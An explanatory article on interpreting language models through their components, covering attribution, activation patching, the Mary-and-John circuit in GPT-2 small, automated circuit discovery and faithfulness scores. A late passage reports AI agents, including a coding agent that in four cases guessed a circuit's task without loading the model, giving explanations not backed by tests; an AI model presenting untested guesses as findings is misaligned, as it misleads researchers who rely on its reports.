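# Explaining Language Models by Their Internal Components: Attribution Methods, Circuit Analysis and Faithfulness

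## How a language model computes, and two traditions of explaining it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its developers choose the training procedure, but no one writes the rules the trained network uses to compute those probabilities. The rules are encoded, in some form, in millions or billions of learned numbers. Several families of methods try to recover them by studying the network's components. A component is any internal part that a researcher can score or change, such as a layer, an attention head or a neuron. Some of the methods come from explainable AI, the study of why a system gave the answer it did. Others come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computation itself. The two fields' techniques now overlap a good deal, and both can produce explanations that look right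 but describe a computation the model does not perform.

### From tokens to logits

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a learned vector for each. Each token position then has a running vector, called the residual stream, which the layers update by adding to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers use it to pass information to one another.

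Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes three shorter vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at the current position against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. It then multiplies this average by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A head "attends" to the positions that get large weights.

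Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks work on one position at a time. A block multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, then applies a nonlinear function to each number. Each result is the activation of one neuron. The block then multiplies the list of activations by another matrix to return to the original size. Apart from a constant, the block's output is the sum of each neuron's activation times a fixed vector for that neuron.

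Since every part adds its output to the same stream, the whole computation unrolls into a sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability. After L layers the stream is

h = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where e is the vector the token started with, a₁ the combined output of the heads in layer 1, m₁ the output of its MLP block, and so on. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI that researchers still use as a test animal, has twelve layers of twelve heads. Its final vector is therefore the sum of 157 pieces: the starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs, leaving aside some constants. Newer models change the insides of the heads and MLP blocks, but the parts still add to a shared stream.

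To choose the next token, the model multiplies the final vector by a table that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because multiplication distributes over addition, each logit is a sum of 157 contributions, one from each piece. These numbers seem to show how much each part of the model contributed, which is why people ask that question about transformers more readily than about most networks.

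Before the final multiplication, the model rescales the stream by a factor that depends on the entire vector, so the shares add up only if that factor is held fixed for the prompt. A more serious limitation is that each share covers only what a part adds directly to the output. A head in layer 5 may also change what a head in layer 9 attends to, but that effect is counted in layer 9's share. Much of the research on components traces these indirect effects.

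### Mary, John and the keys to the cabinet

Indirect object identification is one of two small language tasks that come up often in this work. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". Researchers usually try to explain the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This difference is useful because it cancels effects that the two names share. For example, a component that only signals that some name should come next raises both logits equally, so it doesn't change the difference.

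Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of this type and measured a mean logit difference of 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one (e to the power 3.56). The right name was more likely than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but its mean probability was only 49% because words other than the two names took much of the rest. For the same model, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy. The two percentages can both be correct if they use different scoring rules. If "Mary" is more likely than "John" but "the" is more likely than both, the prompt counts as a success by logit difference and as a failure if "Mary" must be the top prediction.

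To find out which parts of a model produce a logit difference, researchers compare the prompt with a counterfactual input, a minimally changed prompt that has a different correct answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary", for example, makes John the correct answer. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) keeps the order of subtraction the same for both prompts in a pair. Under this convention, the score here is Mary minus John for both prompts, and it should drop from positive to negative. A component with the same activation on both prompts cannot account for the drop.

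Wang and colleagues used a different comparison, the same sentence frame with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and no single answer is right. The choice of comparison affects which components researchers find. A head that registered only that some name had occurred twice would do the same thing in the Mary and John versions, so comparing those two would miss it, while a comparison with three different names would reveal it. Most of the scores that researchers give to components are relative to some comparison of this kind, so a score of zero may reflect the comparison as much as the component.

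The other task is subject-verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are", so the logit difference is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A suitable counterfactual begins "The key to the cabinet". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) built a large agreement test for neural networks in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. Agreement interested them because it follows the structure of the sentence. The verb agrees with "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer to it. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor.

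Their results also show why accuracy alone is a poor guide to what a network computes. They trained an LSTM, a type of network older than the transformer, to predict whether the upcoming verb would be singular or plural, and it erred in 0.83% of cases. A version that received only the common nouns of each sentence, without the other words that reveal its structure, still erred in just 4.2%, because most sentences are easy. On sentences where the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate was about 6%, while the nouns-only version's was 46.4%, close to chance.

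Linzen and colleagues also found that networks trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder sentences, and concluded that such training was not enough. According to the review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), Gulordava and colleagues overturned that conclusion in 2018 by showing that LSTMs trained only this way predicted agreement well in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. The question then became what the models had learned that nobody had set out to teach them.

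### Heatmaps and reverse engineering

Explainable AI began with methods that score inputs. Much of the early work was on image classifiers and typically produced a heatmap (or saliency map) that colours the pixels that mattered. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main methods. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of a picture with grey squares and measured how the prediction changed. Simonyan and colleagues computed gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. LIME, from 2016, fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one input, and SHAP, from 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. With text, the same methods score words. For example, *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*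 (2020) applied attribution to the agreement task, with prompts such as "The keys on the table".

A heatmap may show that "keys" mattered for the choice of "are", but it does not show how the model got from one to the other. Barez and colleagues note this limit for input attribution in general. The same calculations can also score a model's internal components, which is how explainable AI moved beyond inputs. A researcher can switch off an attention head instead of covering pixels, or take the gradient with respect to a neuron instead of an input.

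Mechanistic interpretability started with the internals of models. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI set out to explain, from the weights, how the neurons of image-recognition networks build on one another. Several of them later moved to Anthropic and turned to language models, where Elhage and colleagues compared the aim to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They look for circuits, which are sets of components, with the connections between them, that carry out some behaviour. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which researchers were growing sceptical of.

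Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define explainability as the study of why a system produced an output and interpretability as the study of how it works inside. Research does not divide neatly along this line. Computational linguists had been studying neurons, layers and attention heads in language models since about 2016, and when researchers arrived from computer vision and AI safety forums, some of the linguists complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing old methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four current uses of "mechanistic". In the strictest, research must identify causal mechanisms at the level of a network's intermediate representations. More loosely, the word covers any study of activations or weights. It can also mean any work from the community that formed around Olah's project or, most loosely, any interpretability research. Gradient-based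 attribution, which the term was meant to exclude, has since returned as a standard mechanistic tool. Readers can therefore infer little from the label alone about what a work has established.

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that three supposedly separate fields apply much the same methods to different objects. One scores input features, another training examples, and another internal components, but all three use perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. Perturbation means covering a word, retraining the model without one example, or replacing a head's activation. Gradients estimate the effect of such changes without carrying them out. LIME's linear formula has counterparts for training data (datamodels) and components (COAR). This account of the tools is convincing, but it also means that the fields share weaknesses. Removing one item at a time misses effects that depend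 on several items together, whether those items are heads or pixels.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

In 2019 researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The weights show how much a model draws on each word, they are easy to display, and many papers had presented them as the reason for a prediction. Jain and Wallace tested this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), using LSTMs with an added attention layer rather than transformers. One of their networks gave a film review a strongly negative score of 0.01, with its attention on the word "waste". They then constructed a very different set of weights that emphasized "was", and the score was still 0.01. They argued that the two words could not both be the reason for the score. The attention weights also agreed only weakly with gradient-based measures of which words mattered.

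Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights separately for each review, without using the parts of the network that compute them, so no trained model had ever produced the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, though the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. They then used the weights in a simpler network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights, so the original weights carried information about which words matter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that anyone looking for the one true explanation of a prediction should hesitate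 to rely on attention. They concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) centre *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* on the distinction between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, as when a judge relies on a convincing but false account of why a system predicts that a defendant will reoffend. Asking people to rate explanations does not help measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

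Nor does it help to check whether an explanation is useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, and every heatmap would be false. They also think perfect faithfulness is out of reach, since an explanation simplifies and so loses something, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness in place of a yes or no. Six years later the measurement problem remains. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a range of indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models. (In circuit research "faithfulness" is also the name of one particular score, for how much of a behaviour survives when only the circuit is left intact.)

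### Which part mattered, and what it did

An explanation that covers more is harder to make faithful, and a circuit covers more than a list of scores. Wang and colleagues measured the direct effect of every head in GPT-2 small on the logit difference for the Mary and John sentences, and only a few heads in the last layers stood out. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, counting from zero) raised it, while 10.7 and 11.10 lowered it. From these attribution scores we learn which heads mattered, but not how the three helpful ones come to favour Mary.

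Wang and colleagues then worked backwards to the heads that feed into these three heads. In their account, some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the three late heads away from "John". Those heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it into the output, so the paper calls them name movers. To test this label separately, Wang and colleagues applied each name mover's own weights to the vector for a name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

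*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes up a definition from philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. Attribution scores identify entities. A circuit explanation also says what each entity does and how they connect, and either claim can be wrong even if the scores are right. A circuit explanation can also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLP blocks when they traced their circuit, although they found in a separate check that the model could no longer do the task once they had knocked out every MLP block after the first layer. Their account covers what the heads do with the names but does not explain what those blocks contribute.

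## Activation patching and circuit analysis

A component's direct contribution to a logit leaves out its effects through later components. Activation patching captures both direct and indirect effects. A researcher overwrites one activation while the model is running and lets the change spread through the rest of the model.

### Swapping one activation

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which goes like this for the Mary and John sentences:

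1. Run the model on the original prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt, where the second "John" is now "Mary", and save the activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component (head 9.9 at the last word, say) with its saved value from step 2. Every later layer then computes as usual, using the altered value.
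4. Record the new logit difference and subtract the old one from it. Then repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next component.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the effect in the notation of causal inference:

ΔF(o) = F(do(o ← õ)) − F(o)

Here o is the component's activation in the ordinary run, õ is the replacement, and F is the output under study, such as the logit difference. The "do" means that the researcher sets the activation to õ, instead of looking for prompts on which it happens to have that value. A neuron that is active whenever the answer is "Mary" would look important in a study of correlations even if no later layer used it, but in that case patching it would not change F.

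Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the original prompt, −3.5 on the counterfactual and 2.0 after the patch. The effect is −1.5, or about a fifth of the distance between the two prompts' scores. Some researchers divide by the original score alone, as does *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers. This would give 0.43 for the same patch. Percentages from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

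The patched run differs from the ordinary one only in that activation and its consequences, so any change in the output must come from the patch. This shows only that the component carries some information that differs between the two prompts, and that the model's output depends on that information. The choice of prompts determines which information this is. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that process the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds those that detect the language. Patching misses any information the two prompts share, even if the answer depends heavily on it, and the result may not hold for other kinds of sentence.

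The result also depends on the direction of the swap. Putting counterfactual activations into the original run, as above, tests which components are necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. Denoising puts original activations into the counterfactual run and tests which components are sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two can give different results. Suppose a late component C responds only if two earlier components, A and B, both carry the right signal. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one of them does nothing because the other still carries the wrong signal. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect because the other is enough. A component with an effect of zero may therefore still be part of the mechanism, and some heads do act as backups for others.

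Denoising can also overstate the importance of a late component. The component's saved activation already contains the results of earlier computation, so inserting it may restore the answer even though many other components helped produce that answer.

### Zero, mean and resampled activations

Noising is a form of ablation, which removes a component's information by replacing its activation. The three main kinds are zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero; mean ablation, which sets it to its average over many prompts; and resampling ablation, which uses its value from another prompt, as in the procedure above.

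Replacing an activation with zero is the simplest choice, but often a poor one. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6. Only the variation carries information about the prompt, but later layers may rely on a constant input of about 5. Setting the neuron to zero removes both, so some of the damage may have nothing to do with the task. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small and suspected that this was why. *reward-lens* offers zero ablation when there is no contrasting pair of prompts, with a warning that it puts the model in a state outside its normal range.

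Mean ablation keeps the part of a component's output that is constant across prompts, but the researcher has to decide which prompts to average over. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names, because an average over the Mary and John sentences would keep the information that a name is repeated. They also took a separate average for each sentence template, so that a position holding a verb in one sentence would not get an average over nouns.

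A mean activation may still be a vector that the model never produces. If a head writes "Mary" on half the prompts and "John" on the other half, its mean output is a blend of the two. Chan and colleagues argued in 2022 that zero and mean ablation both take the model too far from activations it could really produce, as Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. A resampled activation is one that the model has computed on another prompt. Conmy and colleagues also prefer resampling, but their stated reason is that more interpretability projects have used it. Resampling still misses whatever the two prompts share. In one of their experiments, Conmy and colleagues found none of the components that depend only on position unless they randomised the information about word positions in the counterfactual prompts.

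### The circuit for Mary and John

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to find which later components a head acts through, which patching the head alone does not show. To test whether head 8.6 acts directly on the name movers, they run the model on the original prompt and on one with three different names, storing the activations from both. In a third run, on the original prompt, they set head 8.6 to its value from the three-name prompt, hold all other heads at their original values, and record the queries that the name movers then compute. In a fourth run, they insert only those queries and measure the logit difference. Any change in it must come from head 8.6 affecting the name movers without going through another head, although the effect may have passed through MLP blocks.

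By tracing effects backwards from the output in this way, Wang and colleagues arrived at the seven groups below. ("S" stands for the subject, "John".)

| Group | Heads | What the heads do | Evidence for the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the last word to "Mary" and copy it to the output | Mean attention of 0.59 to the right name; their weights copy names in general |
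| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits | With the sign reversed, their weights copy names 98% of the time (12% for an average head) |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" | Patching them shifts the name movers' attention towards the first "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition | In random text, 0.1 and 3.0 attend strongly to earlier copies of a token |
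| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first, and also signal the repetition | 5.5 and 6.9 find and continue repeated sequences of random tokens |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Pass information about the first "John" to the word after it, where the induction heads look | The highest attention to the preceding token in random text |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names once the name movers are gone | Their direct effect grows when the name movers are ablated |

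The most informative test concerns the S-inhibition heads. They might tell the name movers which name to avoid ("John") or which position to avoid (the place of the first "John"). Wang and colleagues wrote sentences that reversed one signal and kept the other, and patched the outputs of the S-inhibition heads from these into the original run. Reversing the position signal alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Reversing the name signal alone only lowered it to 1.77, and reversing both gave −3.16. The results fit a simple sum,

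logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each signal counts as 1 if it is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 if the name is an unrelated one. So what these heads pass on is mostly a pointer to a place in the sentence.

The evidence for the earlier heads is weaker. Altering the position signal in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads caused a drop at least 88% as large as the same change did in the S-inhibition heads, which suggests that the signal starts in these earlier heads. But Wang and colleagues did not examine the weights to confirm that duplicate token heads compare tokens, or work out how an induction head's output comes to serve as a pointer.

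Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction based on the circuit. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more errors when the other name is repeated too. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. As they acknowledge, someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The result supports the general idea that the model rules out repeated names more than it supports the role of any particular head.

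### Removing edges automatically

Conmy and colleagues automated the search for a circuit's connections with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It treats the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tests the incoming edges one at a time by replacing the value an edge carries with the value from a counterfactual prompt, while the other remaining edges carry their normal values. It then measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the intact model, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If removing the edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes it permanently. Otherwise, ACDC restores it. The edges that remain form the circuit.

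Each edge has to be tested separately by running the model on the set of prompts again, and there are far more edges than components. In GPT-2 small, a head in the last layer can receive the starting vector and the outputs of 132 earlier heads and 11 MLP blocks. Each of these 144 sources can affect the head's query, key or value, which makes 432 edges into a single head. The whole graph has 32,923 edges. Doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of edges, and a bigger model also takes longer to run each time. The tests cannot all run at once, because each depends on which edges have already been removed. ACDC took eight minutes on one graphics processor for a simpler graph that did not separate queries, keys and values, but some runs that kept many edges took hours. This amount of computation is the main reason for estimating effects from gradients instead.

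On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges. All of them belonged to a circuit other researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. On the Mary and John sentences, one run found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues list, but missed the negative name movers, which lower the score of the right answer. Removing these heads therefore improves the logit difference, and ACDC did not find them at any threshold when it used that measure. With KL divergence and a much lower threshold, it found them in a graph of 443 edges that also contained several heads Wang and colleagues had not reported.

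The circuit therefore depends a good deal on the user's choice of metric and replacement values. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC recovers the Mary and John edges, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 chance. It scored 0.869 with KL divergence and 0.589 with logit difference. The replacement values made as much difference. On two tiny transformers that implement known programs, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly with zero ablation and did badly with resampling. On GPT-2 small, resampling usually worked better.

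Even a test of a single edge mixes several effects, as Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) point out in *IPE*. Changing what one MLP block sends to another alters the second block's output, and that change then spreads along every path from there. Their method instead measures one complete path from input to output at a time. There are too many paths to test them all, so the method builds paths backwards from the output and extends only those with a large enough effect. On the Mary and John task, it recovered 97.5% of the components in the published circuit but only 47.6% of the edges.

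The published edges may be part of the problem. Wang and colleagues drew connections between groups of heads. To list edges for their own comparison, Conmy and colleagues joined every head in one group to every head in the next, which gave 1,041 edges. They warn that a standard built this way probably includes unnecessary edges and misses important ones.

### Faithfulness and completeness as numbers

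A search of this kind produces a candidate circuit. To check it, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit at once and see how much of the behaviour is left. They also do the reverse and ablate only the circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) turns the two results into ratios:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

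Here m is the average score on the task, such as the logit difference. M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, M∖C is the model with only the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Subtracting m(∅) avoids crediting the circuit with the score that remains when everything is ablated.

In an invented example, the full model scores 3.0, the fully ablated model 0.2, the circuit alone 2.6, and the model without the circuit 0.5. Faithfulness is (2.6 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 2.4 / 2.8 = 0.86. Completeness is (0.5 − 0.2) / 2.8 = 0.11. Completeness is the share of the behaviour that remains without the circuit, so the name is confusing because a lower value is better. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

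Both ratios are needed. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, each able to do the whole task. A researcher who finds only one gets a faithfulness of 1, but ablating it leaves the other intact, so completeness is also 1, the worst result. Size matters too, because a circuit made up of the entire model scores perfectly on both ratios without explaining anything. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) measures size as the share of edges that the circuit keeps, and notes that smaller circuits tend to be less faithful.

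Faithfulness can also exceed 1. If the circuit in the example left out some negative heads and scored 3.4, the ratio would be 1.14. This is good if the aim is to find a circuit that performs the task well, but a circuit that outperforms the model is not an accurate picture of it. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) therefore separately measures how well circuits perform and how closely they match the model.

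Wang and colleagues used older definitions of faithfulness and completeness. They measured faithfulness as the gap between the logit differences of the model and the circuit. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's score. A smaller version, without the backup and negative name movers, came closer, with a gap of 0.1. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The full circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but the smaller one failed. When they searched for the most damaging sets, both circuits failed badly, with gaps of up to 3.09 for the full circuit, against an original logit difference of 3.56. The 87% fairly summarizes how well the circuit does the task alone, though it depends on the kind of ablation. The model also has other ways of doing the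 task that the circuit leaves out.

### From locating a circuit to explaining it

None of these scores depends on the labels given to the heads, so the same 26 heads would still reach 87% if every label in the table were wrong. Explaining what the parts of a circuit do is a separate task from finding the circuit, and it has been harder to automate.

Published labels are not always reliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in another small model, Pythia-160M, that earlier researchers had called a previous token head. In 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The discrepancy came up because they had built an agent on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 to explain six published circuits. The agent designed its own experiments, and its explanations matched those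 of the human experts fairly well. But the same language model did about as well when it was given a fixed set of results and had to answer in one go. It also showed signs of having memorised at least one of the circuits, so agreement with the experts was weak evidence that the agent had worked anything out.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers rather than famous circuits. Other researchers had trained these transformers to follow short known programs, such as one that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Because the programs are known, Khan and colleagues could write down the correct role of each of the 163 components in the circuits, giving each role a description in words and one of five tags, such as "aggregator" or "mapper".

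Their agent gets the circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it writes code to observe the activations, proposes a hypothesis, and plans and runs an experiment to test it, such as an ablation or a patch. If the hypothesis fails, the agent can propose another, up to a total of three. Finally, it assigns the tags and describes what the whole circuit computes. Two language models graded the written answers, and the lower grade counted. On a sample, their grades agreed well with those of human judges. Scores range from 0 to 1, except those for the test plans, which human judges rated from 0 to 2 on 17 components.

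| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component descriptions | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Soundness of test plans (0–2) | 1.41 | 1.24 | 1.71 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The tag scores look better than they are because 72 of the 163 components are mappers, so an agent that always answered "mapper" would get 0.44. The descriptions are a harder test, and no model scored above 0.59 on them. The circuits are also small, averaging about two components each.

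The agent was better at proposing hypotheses than at testing them. Human judges rated how well the hypotheses fitted the agent's own observations, and the three stronger models averaged 1.94 out of 2. In one case, the agent supposed that an MLP block detected spam words by combining information from earlier tokens. It planned to patch the block, ablate one neuron and look for a drop in performance. A drop would show that the block matters, but not that it combines information. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run, often because of mistakes with array shapes or software tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more reliable code but planned weaker tests. Developers have released stronger models since, and coding errors may be easier to fix than poor test plans.

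The agents often described tasks correctly without proper tests. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of tasks that their agent described correctly fell from 0.83 to 0.69 with Gemini and only from 0.63 to 0.60 with GPT-5.4. They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without the prescribed steps. It matched their own agent in how often it described the overall task correctly (0.767 for both), but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four cases it never loaded the model and guessed the task from the examples, which a reader could not tell from the final explanation alone.

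Guessing worked less well on a naturally trained model. Khan and colleagues tested three of the agents on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The researchers had already established the components' roles with their own interventions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had given the best explanations of the small circuits, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that only correlated with the answer for a cause of it.

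## Estimating a component's effect from gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component it tests. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position to patch for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B. Gradients let researchers estimate all the effects at once. The formula for this estimate comes from explainable AI, where researchers first used it to score pixels and words.

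### From gradient times input to attribution patching

In a linear model, each input contributes its coefficient times its value. If the output is 2x₁ + 5x₂, and the inputs are 3 and 1, then the first input contributes 6 and the second 5. A deep network has no fixed coefficients, so gradient times input uses the gradient for each input instead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this method a reasonable starting point. One version multiplies the gradient by the difference between the input and a baseline, such as a black image, instead of by the input itself.

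Attribution patching applies the same formula to a component. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes it as a linear approximation to activation patching. With o and õ again standing for the component's original and counterfactual activations, and F for the logit difference, the estimate is

ΔF(o) ≈ (õ − o) · ∂F/∂o

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a head writes only two numbers, which change from (1.0, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.9), and the gradients are 2.0 and −0.5. The estimated effect is −0.8 × 2.0 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = −1.8. The formula treats the rest of the model as linear, with the gradient at the original activation as its slope. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) note in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that this is essentially gradient times input with a baseline. The counterfactual prompt provides the baseline here, instead of the black image.

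The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and save every activation again.
3. Run a backward pass from the logit difference on the original prompt, and save the gradient for every activation.

One backward pass provides the gradients for every component because backpropagation starts at the output and calculates each layer's gradients from those of the layer after it. By the time it reaches the first layer, it has calculated the gradients for all the others. Attribution patching keeps these gradients, then scores each component with only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

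Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster than patching each head separately for a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The model has 1,200 heads, so patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which is about as long as four forward passes because a backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward one.

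Nanda recommends attribution patching for finding candidate components, which researchers can then test by actually patching them. Overestimates do little harm because this test exposes them. Underestimates are worse because researchers won't test components with low scores. Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of finding the most influential components in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, including patching components in groups. Attribution patching needed the least computation overall. They suggest checking for missed components by patching random subsets of the low scorers, which gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect remaining among them.

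### Scoring connections

Edge attribution patching extends the method from components to the connections between them. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use the fact that a component's input is the sum of what earlier components have written. If only the edge from head u to head v carries its counterfactual value, v's input changes by exactly the change in u's output. The score is therefore

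score(u → v) = (change in u's output) · (gradient with respect to v's input)

All the edges into v share the second factor, so the same three passes are enough to score every edge in the model. Syed and colleagues then rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keep the top ones as the circuit.

Edge attribution patching was tested against published circuits for three tasks: the Mary and John sentences, the year task, and one in which a four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function. It recovered the circuits better than ACDC on two of the three, although ACDC tests every edge with a real patch. On the Python task, however, its estimates correlated weakly with the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice as large as those effects. Running ACDC on the edges that survived the gradient ranking gave better results than the ranking alone.

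Agreement with a published circuit is also a weak test. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest circuit from edge attribution patching that contained at least 90% of the components in the published Mary and John circuit had zero faithfulness.

### Where a straight line misleads

Suppose a unit computes f(a) = min(a, 1), so its output rises with a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat. The activation a is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But the gradient at a = 3 is zero, so attribution patching estimates the effect as (0 − 3) × 0 = 0.

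This problem occurs with attention weights in real models. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in the score barely alters the weight, even if the counterfactual score would move attention elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues found many influential queries and keys that attribution patching had ranked low for this reason. They fixed many of these errors by recomputing the softmax exactly with the counterfactual query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

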